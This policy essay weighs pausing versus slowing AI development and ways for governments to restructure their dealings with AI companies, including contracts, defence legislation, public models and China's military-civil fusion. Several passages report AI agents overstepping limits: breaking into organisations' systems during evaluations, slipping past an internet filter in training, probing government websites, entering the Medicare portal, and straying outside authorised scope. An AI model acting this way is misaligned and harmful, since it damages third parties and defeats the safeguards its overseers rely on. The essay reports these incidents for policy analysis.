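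In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei complains that political institutions move too slowly for AI, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. His essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that month that companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. ANI's account doesn't give a number of months for any slowdown. Companies have begun to take only the first step, which doesn't slow development by itself.

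### Pausing and slowing

A pause gives institutions a fixed amount of extra time, whereas a lasting slowdown gives them more the longer it continues. Suppose the best models' time horizon doubles every four months. The table compares no change, a six-month pause by all developers, and a lasting slowdown in which the time horizon doubles every eight months.

| | Growth after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Growth in an 18-month delay that starts after year 1 |
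|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold | 23-fold |
| Six-month pause at the start | 3-fold | 23-fold | 181-fold | 23-fold |
| Doubling time of eight months | 3-fold | 8-fold | 23-fold | 5-fold |

After a year, the pause and the slowdown have had the same effect. If an institution needs 18 months to write a rule, the pause helps only if it happens while officials are writing. AI grows eightfold during their work if the whole pause falls within those 18 months, but 23-fold if they start after the pause ends.

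A doubling time of eight months is close to the seven-month average that Kwa and colleagues measured from 2019 onwards, so the slowdown would be less drastic than it sounds. It would return AI to roughly its older pace, which few people called slow at the time.

Real pauses would probably achieve less than the table suggests. Developers that stop training but keep buying chips and improving their methods can make up some of the lost time afterwards. If they recover half of it, a six-month pause becomes a three-month delay. A fixed testing period before release has a similar limitation. If every model must be tested for two months, customers get each one two months late, but models improve as fast as before and the developer can use them internally during the tests. To slow the improvement, companies or governments would have to limit what goes into the research, such as computing power or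 the use of AI to develop its successors.

Extra time also helps only if institutions use it. METR could have used a pause well. It warned in May 2026 that its tasks were too short for the newest models, and published results from longer ones in November. If models had not improved in those six months, the new tests would have been ready for the best models. Congress seems less likely to use the time well, since it left Senator Markey's civil rights bill without a vote for more than a year before he reintroduced it. A slowdown might even make legislators less willing to act if it led to fewer alarming incidents, because the Trump administration set up its AI task force only after a series of them. A pause would be easier to defend if it had a specific task to finish, such as building a test or a reporting system, and a date on which it would end even if the task was unfinished.

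### What happened when companies stopped

Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during external cyber evaluations. The company wrote on 31 August that it had halted such evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

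OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Reuters.

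| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for release of its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it is confident in additional safeguards |

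The September pause had a condition for ending but no date. In November OpenAI agreed to let METR assess monitoring in its largest reinforcement-learning run, which suggests that training on that scale had resumed or would soon resume.

These pauses gave engineers time to repair safeguards, but they were too short to help a legislature. If every developer had stopped for two weeks, the best time horizon on any later date would have been only about 8% shorter. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. Still, the pauses are evidence that a company will stop on its own for a few weeks when a specific fault makes it risky to continue.

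### Anthropic's changed pledge

Longer pauses are harder for a company with close competitors. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

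This condition makes sense for a single company. A developer with a four-month lead can stop for three months and still be ahead, while one that is level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it stops. But the condition frees Anthropic from having to pause when the race is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to cut tests short.

Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Amodei's second step, coordination across the industry, is meant to solve this problem, so his essay doesn't contradict the February change. But Anthropic is now asking the industry for restraint that it no longer promises to exercise alone.

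### Would China catch up?

Opponents of a slowdown fear that China would use the time to overtake the United States. Suppose models in both countries double their time horizon every four months and American developers are eight months, or two doublings, ahead. The Americans would lose their lead in eight months if they alone paused, or in 16 if they alone slowed to a doubling time of eight months. A country acting alone can therefore gain only limited time, and the amount depends on its lead, which nobody can measure well. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

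The United States can try to lengthen its lead by restricting China's access to chips. In November it tightened its restrictions and stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. This has reportedly slowed some Chinese models (Anews, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026), though Alibaba is now training its next model on its own chips and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Chinese developers might also slow down if American ones did. Willison quotes Anthropic's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on large amounts of another model's output. If Chinese developers depend on this as much as Anthropic implies, they would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. But Anthropic competes with them, so it has a reason to overstate the copying.

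Chip restrictions also make an agreement harder to reach. China's foreign ministry warned on 4 December against a "technological iron curtain", and a government that thinks its rival is holding it back has little reason to accept a slowdown that preserves the rival's lead. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi calls for international cooperation on AI, but that he also supports open-source models and spreading AI to poorer countries. Cooperation of that kind wouldn't necessarily slow AI development.

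### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though apparently not about its pace. They held their first dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. After Trump and Xi met later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though only the American one uses the term "super intelligence".

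Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release and on keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The second session was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. On 4 December it was still unclear whether the session had taken place.

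The warning channel is unfinished too. Ten days before the planned session, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Even then, the channel couldn't carry news of an incident that the developer hadn't discovered, as was the case in the first weeks after the Medicare break-in.

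Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, a drone could choose its own targets in an operation that a general had ordered. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, so none shows which version the presidents meant.

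Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, suggests that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared testing requirement would delay both countries' products, so neither government would have to describe it as a slowdown. Like any fixed testing period, however, it would delay releases without slowing development.

### Checking compliance

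An agreement to slow AI development depends on being able to catch anyone who breaks it. Inspectors can find large data centres but can't see what they compute, and the United States has trouble tracking even the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips to China.

A pause is easier to check than a slower rate of development because any large training run during a pause would break the agreement. To enforce a slower rate, such as a doubling time of eight months, inspectors would have to measure progress, and METR's estimates of progress depend heavily on its choice of tasks. A workable slowdown would therefore have to limit something countable, such as computing power, though developers could still make progress within that limit by finding more efficient methods.

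Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose a cheater needs four months to gain one doubling, and monthly inspections each have an independent 50% chance of catching it. The cheater would get through all four inspections only about 6% of the time. Evaluators who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI might achieve that detection rate in the United States. Chinese and American inspectors in each other's laboratories are much harder to imagine, since they'd see the secrets both governments most want to protect.

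### Competition law and profit

Companies that agree among themselves to slow AI development may break American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. Good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition and the engineers couldn't overrule that decision.

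A company can still pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The safest way for companies to slow down together is under a law that requires it or exempts it from antitrust rules. Such a law would also leave the decision to lawmakers whom voters can remove.

The leading companies might also support a slowdown out of self-interest. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and then earns $1 billion a month after running costs. Its developer makes a profit of $1 billion if a better model replaces it after six months, but $7 billion if it lasts a year. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could also keep today's leaders ahead. That wouldn't make a slowdown wrong, and lawmakers can design it to limit how much the leaders gain. For example, a cap on the largest training runs would restrict the leaders while letting smaller competitors catch up.

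### Delayed benefits and political opposition

Slowing AI development harms people who would have benefited from better models sooner. Suppose a new generation of models would save 100,000 lives a year through new medicines, so that a six-month pause would lead to 50,000 deaths. If the pause is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it saves more lives than it loses, on average, only if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than one in 2,000. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers. Many firms could spend years putting existing models to use, so a pause would hurt them less than it would hurt research, where scientists may need the best model available.

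President Trump emphasises the benefits of AI. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Daily Jagran quotes him as saying in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. These statements come close to refusing what the July letter asked his government to support.

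Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. A delay like Meta's can work when a company finds a problem before release, but it doesn't prevent harm from unreleased models, such as the Medicare break-in. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in a 22 November essay, where he said researchers would have to depart from the "default path" for people to keep control. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

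Trump's administration has been more willing to hold back individual products than his speeches suggest, as its June restrictions on Anthropic's models showed.

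## How should the relationship between states and AI companies change?

Extra time would be of limited use to a government that still relied on a handful of companies for its AI models and much of its knowledge about them. Proposals to change that relationship range from better contracts to nationalisation. A good reform should shorten institutional lag and limit abuse by both companies and governments. Companies can hide faults or exploit a customer that can't switch suppliers, while governments can use AI against their own citizens or punish a supplier that criticises them.

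| Option, from least to most state control | Institutional lag | Abuse by companies | Abuse by government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better contracts | Shorter for adoption | Less | Little change |
| Limits on use in statute | Smaller rule gap once passed | Less | Less |
| Disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules | Little change | Less | Less |
| Public staff, computing power and models | Shorter, after years of building | Less | Possibly more |
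| Compulsory orders and equity stakes | Orders can take effect in days | Mixed | More |
| A government-run project | Unclear | Much less | Much more |

### Contracts that keep a choice of supplier

A ministry can rewrite a contract at the next renewal without a vote in parliament. The Pentagon already has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, but a second supplier helps only if an office can move its work to that supplier. To make that possible, the office puts a layer of software between its applications and the model, so that an application sends the same request whichever model is in use. The office also keeps its own instructions, data and test questions with known good answers. Before a switch, staff run the questions through both models and fix whatever the new one gets wrong.

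Suppose an office loses its supplier once every five years. Without preparation it needs six months to replace the model, so it loses 1.2 months of use a year on average. With a tested reserve it needs two weeks, and loses 0.1 months a year. The reserve is worth having if it costs less per year than about 9% of the system's annual value to the office.

Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures* describes several such terms in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Pentagon would have to buy AI hardware and cloud services competitively, prioritise technology that works with several vendors, and stop contractors from using its information to train commercial products. The last term protects military data, but suppliers would learn less from military users' problems. According to War on the Rocks,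 both the House and Senate bills would by default let the government share a contract's technical data with other firms that work for it. The Senate version is narrower and doesn't settle how this would apply to commercial suppliers.

Contracts can also address much of the D.C. Circuit's worry that a supplier might train its next model to refuse military tasks. The buyer would receive each new version before it went live, with a list of known changes in behaviour, and could keep running the old version until the new one passed its tests. If testing took three weeks and time horizons doubled every four months, the military would be using a model with a horizon about 11% shorter than the newest one's. That is a small loss, and three weeks fits within the Pentagon's 30-day target. Testers could still miss a rare refusal, but the military could then return to the old version.

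Somebody has to negotiate these terms well. Bowne recommends training Pentagon staff in commercial contracts, in flexible agreements and in AI itself.

Having several suppliers protects the government much better than it protects the public. The government can replace a company that overcharges or hides a fault, but it can also replace one that refuses to support surveillance. The easier it is to swap models, the less any one supplier's limits restrain the government.

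### Who should set the limits on use

The Anthropic case left open who should decide how the military may use a model. Suppliers are unelected, defence officials would be setting limits on themselves, and Congress, which has the best claim to decide, usually takes the longest. Bowne suggests that the Pentagon develop an ethical framework with industry, academics and foreign partners, which would at least move the argument out of individual sales negotiations.

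Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits, which suggests handling them differently. A limit based on unreliability can go into the contract, along with a test the model must pass before the limit is lifted. For example, a contract could forbid using a model to identify vehicles as targets until its error rate is below one in 1,000. Testers would need about 3,000 trials in a row without an error to be 95% confident of that. If a person needs ten minutes to check each trial, the checking takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. Making the trials realistic would be much harder, because an enemy will try to confuse the model in ways the testers didn't think of.

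Limits that protect citizens' rights belong in a statute. They shouldn't expire when the model improves, because a more capable model makes surveillance cheaper, and they shouldn't depend on which company won the contract.

### The defence authorisation act for 2027

The National Defense Authorization Act is the yearly law in which Congress sets defence policy. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 on 22 July 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June, but a vote to begin debate failed in July, and the full Senate hadn't taken up the bill by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff of the House and Senate armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that Congress might publish the compromise within days.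 If Congress doesn't enact a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire.

Several legislators also introduced bills. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* and Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026) describe the main ones.

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's rules on military AI | Require human judgement over force and records of target selection, and bar AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Approved in committee, but not by the full Senate |
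| Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Ban lethal strikes by autonomous systems without human authorisation, and mass surveillance with AI at home | Introduced in March |
| Adam Schiff's HALO Act | Give a named commander final authority, and require a new review after major AI updates | Introduced in June |
| Kirsten Gillibrand's bill | Restrict military AI, including its use in nuclear targeting | Introduced in June; the committee left out the targeting ban |
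| House programme for reporting AI incidents | Track and fix AI faults across the Pentagon | Passed by the House |
| Sam Liccardo's amendment | Stop agencies from retaliating against companies that limit how their products are used | Failed along party lines in March |

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the Senate committee's rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The rules repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Pentagon's own directive, but add more specific duties. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Investigators would need these records after a strike like the one in Minab.

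These rules would not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the committee also wants the Pentagon to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed". Slotkin's requirement of human authorisation is stricter. The committee's version would mainly make existing policy harder to weaken, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute.

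Small differences in wording change what the bills cover. The Pentagon's directive applies to weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. The definition in Office of Senator Schiff's *HALO Act Text* (2026) covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Unless another clause excludes them, a literal reading of "or" would include Ukraine's guidance modules, which only steer a drone to a target its pilot has chosen. The Reed-Coons text, from the Office of Senator Coons (2026), would require personnel to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons that use AI. A drone built to keep flying after jamming cuts its radio link can't send back any data, so lawyers would have to decide whether it complies.

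Rules for weapons also don't cover software like Maven, which proposes targets for people to attack. The House committee wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This would bring the rules closer to how American forces use AI.

The proposals on surveillance are harder to judge. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the Senate draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, but the Arms Control Association finds the draft's protections less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. Schiff's bill would forbid acquiring personal data in violation of federal privacy protections and profiling people solely because of constitutionally protected activities. Neither prohibition would clearly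 stop an agency that lawfully buys location data and has a second reason for profiling someone, which is close to the case Anthropic worried about. The broader Senate ban might stop it, depending on the exceptions.

Slotkin argues that the Anthropic dispute might not have happened if such limits had already been law, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. She is probably partly right, because a supplier can accept "any lawful use" more easily when the law contains the limits, and the Pentagon could no longer object that a company was making policy. The two sides might still have disagreed about whether Claude was reliable enough. Because Liccardo's amendment failed, a supplier that asks for extra limits still risks retaliation. Congress could reduce that risk by stating that an openly negotiated contract term does not make a company a supply-chain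 risk.

If Congress enacts the Senate's rules in December, they will become law about ten months after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. Congress can move this fast because it passes a defence act every year and can attach urgent matters to it. It can also correct the rules a year later. However, leaders settle the final text in private, where lobbying can be effective. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed an export measure from the bill. In 2026, three tougher measures on chips and chipmaking equipment survived the same stage with few changes.

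The rules would also need someone to enforce them. The Senate committee assigns the Pentagon's central testing office to check that autonomous systems work against realistic enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Reed is in line to chair the committee from January and could reintroduce his text if the bill expires, though President Trump could veto the resulting bill.

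### Conflicts of interest and disclosure

US law bars most federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. It does not cover adult children's investments, and it exempts the president and vice president. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The investigation does not itself establish that they did. Requiring officials to step aside from decisions about companies in which close relatives hold large stakes would remove the need to work out their motives afterwards.

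Rules on moving between government and AI companies are harder to set, because strict limits could reduce conflicts of interest but also keep experts out of government. Retired generals and admirals may not lobby the Pentagon for one or two years, depending on rank, but they can join a supplier's board at once. Congress could restrict their later jobs for longer, or bar people who have recently worked for AI companies from joining the government. But governments are already short of people who understand the newest models, and an engineer's knowledge would go out of date during a long wait between jobs. Governments would lose less expertise by requiring officials to publish their interests and stay out of decisions about a recent employer.

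Congress could also end the exemption that keeps many flexible AI agreements off the government's spending website. The Pentagon would then publish each agreement's supplier, value and any limits on use, and give classified details to congressional committees. This would take officials a few days and make it much easier to notice when the Pentagon favours a supplier or weakens a limit. The Pentagon can fairly object that an enemy might learn something about its plans from a list of forbidden uses, so some terms would have to stay secret. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee in January, wants to examine contracts and other financial support for private companies, according to Greenberg Traurig.

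### Separating buyers from overseers

Emil Michael's roles as a Pentagon buyer and as the designer of an incident-reporting system conflict, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's roles did. The commission both promoted the nuclear power industry and regulated its safety until Congress split it in 1974. The new safety regulator had no duty to help the industry grow, but companies have since complained that it approves reactors far too slowly.

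Congress created the Pentagon's testing office in 1983 because the armed services were judging their own weapons. Recent cuts to the office show that a separate body can still lose most of its capacity if the people it checks control its budget. An overseer of military AI would need its own technical staff, funding that the Pentagon can't withdraw and a duty to report directly to Congress.

Separation doesn't have to cause much delay. If a purchase takes three months and an independent review takes two, doing one after the other takes five months, but starting them together takes only three. The reviewers would need the model when negotiations start, which a contract could require.

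### Public staff, computers and models

Government testers with their own computers can find out what a model does without waiting for the developer to tell them. Johansen and Kruck add that a state gains influence over companies by building enough capacity to manage without them. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the US government to go further and build AI itself, so that national security doesn't depend on a few dominant companies.

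Switzerland has shown that a small country can produce a public model. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, which they had trained on a public supercomputer. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training usually takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so this version would have taken roughly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below the threshold for extra duties in the EU's AI Act. Apertus was not a frontier model even when it appeared, but any government can inspect, run and alter it without a company's permission.

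If time horizons doubled every four months, a public model one year behind the frontier would have a horizon about one-eighth as long as the best model's. When the best model could do 16-hour tasks, the public one could do two-hour tasks. That would be enough for much office work and would give a ministry a fallback in a dispute with a supplier, but the public model would be far less useful against hackers who had the best model.

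The Trump administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is close to Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. The administration sought the money as part of a $350 billion package to be passed through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In July the House agreed to a defence package of at most $60 billion, and the AI infrastructure would take more than three-quarters of that. A stopgap budget also bars the Pentagon from starting most new programmes until at least 11 December. A state that wants to depend less on companies can therefore lose a year before it buys any computers, and it would still need a good model to run on them.

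Smaller steps would cost much less. A draft by the House Armed Services Committee would list testing facilities across the country, including those at universities and companies, and allow the Pentagon to set up regional testing hubs. More testers would help governments understand new models sooner, even if the state never trains its own.

Publicly owned models could also make abuse by governments easier. An agency that owns its model doesn't need a supplier's agreement to use it for surveillance, and no company's engineers will notice if it does. Statutory limits and independent overseers are therefore more necessary when governments own their models.

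### Compulsory orders

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' and can demand information from them. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act to require companies to report on the largest AI training runs and the results of safety tests. That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, well before the agent incidents of 2026.

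Governments can effectively order a company to report information or stop an activity, because officials can soon tell whether it has obeyed. Ordering a company to invent something is much less effective, since engineers who object can leave or do the minimum. Courts should also be able to review any order, because without review officials can use it against a company they merely dislike.

A US president who wanted to nationalise a frontier developer would probably need a new law. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress.

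Informal pressure has fewer safeguards, because a company has no formal order to challenge when a president telephones its board. In November 2026 Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, 11 days after he resigned. Lau and colleagues report that Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed the directors to do so.

### Equity stakes

The US government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, a month after the Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. Supporters of such stakes argue that taxpayers should share in the profits when public money rescues a company or helps it grow. But a stake doesn't necessarily bring control. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

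A stake in a frontier developer would give the government a financial reason to regulate it gently. If the government owned 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety order that reduced the company's value by 5% would cost taxpayers $5 billion on paper. The government would also regulate that company's competitors, and might treat them worse. Taxing all AI companies' profits instead would avoid both problems.

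The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to restrict the Pentagon's direct investments, create a board to oversee them and require briefings on them, according to Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*. These safeguards would make favouritism easier to detect, but the government would still have a conflict of interest when regulating companies it partly owns. Owning a stake also doesn't help officials understand a company's AI models sooner.

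### A government-run project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that equals or surpasses people at every mental task. It wanted the United States to build such a system before China did. The commission proposed long-term government contracts for private AI, cloud and data-centre companies rather than a state laboratory.

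In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, with companies working under it. He thought start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that an elected president and a chain of command should control a technology with such military power, rather than a chief executive. Charles Jennings, who had run an AI company, called for outright nationalisation in *Politico* in 2023 because he didn't expect ordinary regulation to control AI.

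The point about legitimacy is serious. A state project would also shorten the first step of institutional lag, because the government would own the records of every training run, but those records would help only if someone read them.

Merging AI developers into a classified government project would make it harder to recruit and keep staff. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. The project would exclude many of the foreigners and might take months to vet everyone else. Others would leave because of the pay or because they didn't want to build weapons. Government procedures could slow the work further, as they slowed Replicator. People who want AI to develop more slowly might welcome these delays, but a merger could also speed up development. If three equally large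 developers pooled their computers, they could use three times as much computing power in a single training run.

Secrecy could also widen the rule gap. Companies disclosed most of the agent incidents of 2026 themselves, though late, and Australia questioned OpenAI publicly. A classified American project might never have told the Australian government that its agent had entered the Medicare portal.

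The most serious objection to a single state project is that it would concentrate power. Hadshar and Davidson (2024) argue in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* that competing projects can check each other and that merging them would remove this protection. They think the effect on the race with China is much less clear, and they tentatively oppose a single project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival might sabotage a Manhattan Project for AI before it succeeded. Rivals already tend to treat American companies' progress as American power, and a state project would confirm that view.

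Both sides are guessing to some extent, since no democracy has nationalised a frontier developer. The atomic bomb is the usual precedent, but the government ran that project when there was no private industry to take over. The argument also depends on how powerful people expect AI to become. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, a state monopoly would have serious drawbacks and little purpose.

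### China's military-civil fusion

China has tried closer state direction for longer. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and two years later the Communist Party set up a commission under him to run it. The policy aims to open defence contracts to civilian firms, share laboratories and data between civilian and military researchers, and turn commercial technology into weapons. American officials have often described it as a system in which every Chinese company serves the army. Kania and Laskai (2021), in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, call this an exaggeration and say China was still struggling to overcome barriers between the two sectors.

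The policy appears to have had some success since then. In CSET's 2025 study of Chinese military AI contracts, most of the repeat winners were firms that reported no state ownership, and about two-thirds of those firms had started after 2010. State-owned defence groups were still among the largest winners. The study shows that young private firms can sell AI to the Chinese military, but not that they deliver it faster than American firms. State direction may not be what brought them in, since the Pentagon has also attracted new suppliers with money and simpler contracts.

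Close state direction has not removed the usual obstacles to military adoption of AI in China. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts, who complained of poor military data, weak networks and sensors, and inadequate testing. American officers describe much the same problems. The Chinese experts may overstate these problems to win funding, but they have little reason to invent them.

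Corruption has caused further delay. In 2024 China's Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run the military's weapons buying, for bribery. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported that arms revenues at China's largest weapons companies had fallen by 10% in 2024, as corruption cases led officials to postpone or cancel major contracts. Party control over buyers and suppliers did not prevent conflicts of interest, which may have grown larger before anyone acted because China has no independent courts or free press to expose them early.

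Chinese companies also have less power to limit how the army uses their products. Unitree, which makes robot dogs, signed a public pledge in 2022 not to arm its robots. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers training with robot dogs that carried rifles and looked like Unitree's. The company has said it doesn't sell to the military, and a buyer could have obtained the robots through someone else. An American supplier could at least sue over a broken contract, as Anthropic sued over its exclusion.

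### What Chinese procurement records can show

Much of this evidence comes from notices that the Chinese military publishes and foreign researchers translate. *China's Military AI Wish List* (CSET, 2026) draws on thousands of requests for bids from 2023 and 2024 to describe the AI that military units wanted for command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. Award notices show who won the contracts. Together, the two kinds of notice are good evidence of what units ask for and what kinds of organisation supply it, and they are harder to fake than speeches about strategy.

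Neither kind of notice shows whether the supplier delivered a working product or whether soldiers use it. Secret contracts, which probably include many of the most important ones, don't appear in either. Counting contracts can also mislead. A start-up with ten $50,000 contracts has ten times as many as a state-owned group with one $50 million contract, but only a hundredth of the money.

Translation also introduces errors. The Chinese word *zhineng* can mean "intelligent" or just "smart", as in a smart lock, so a keyword search can count ordinary electronics as military AI. Researchers can correct this by reading the notices, but they still have to decide how much AI a product must contain to count.

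A company's name in a notice doesn't prove that the company cooperated either. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a military contractor can download them and build on them without the company's help or knowledge. An American analyst who counts such tenders as proof of fusion between DeepSeek and the army may be counting contractors that only used the same freely available files as a university in Europe.
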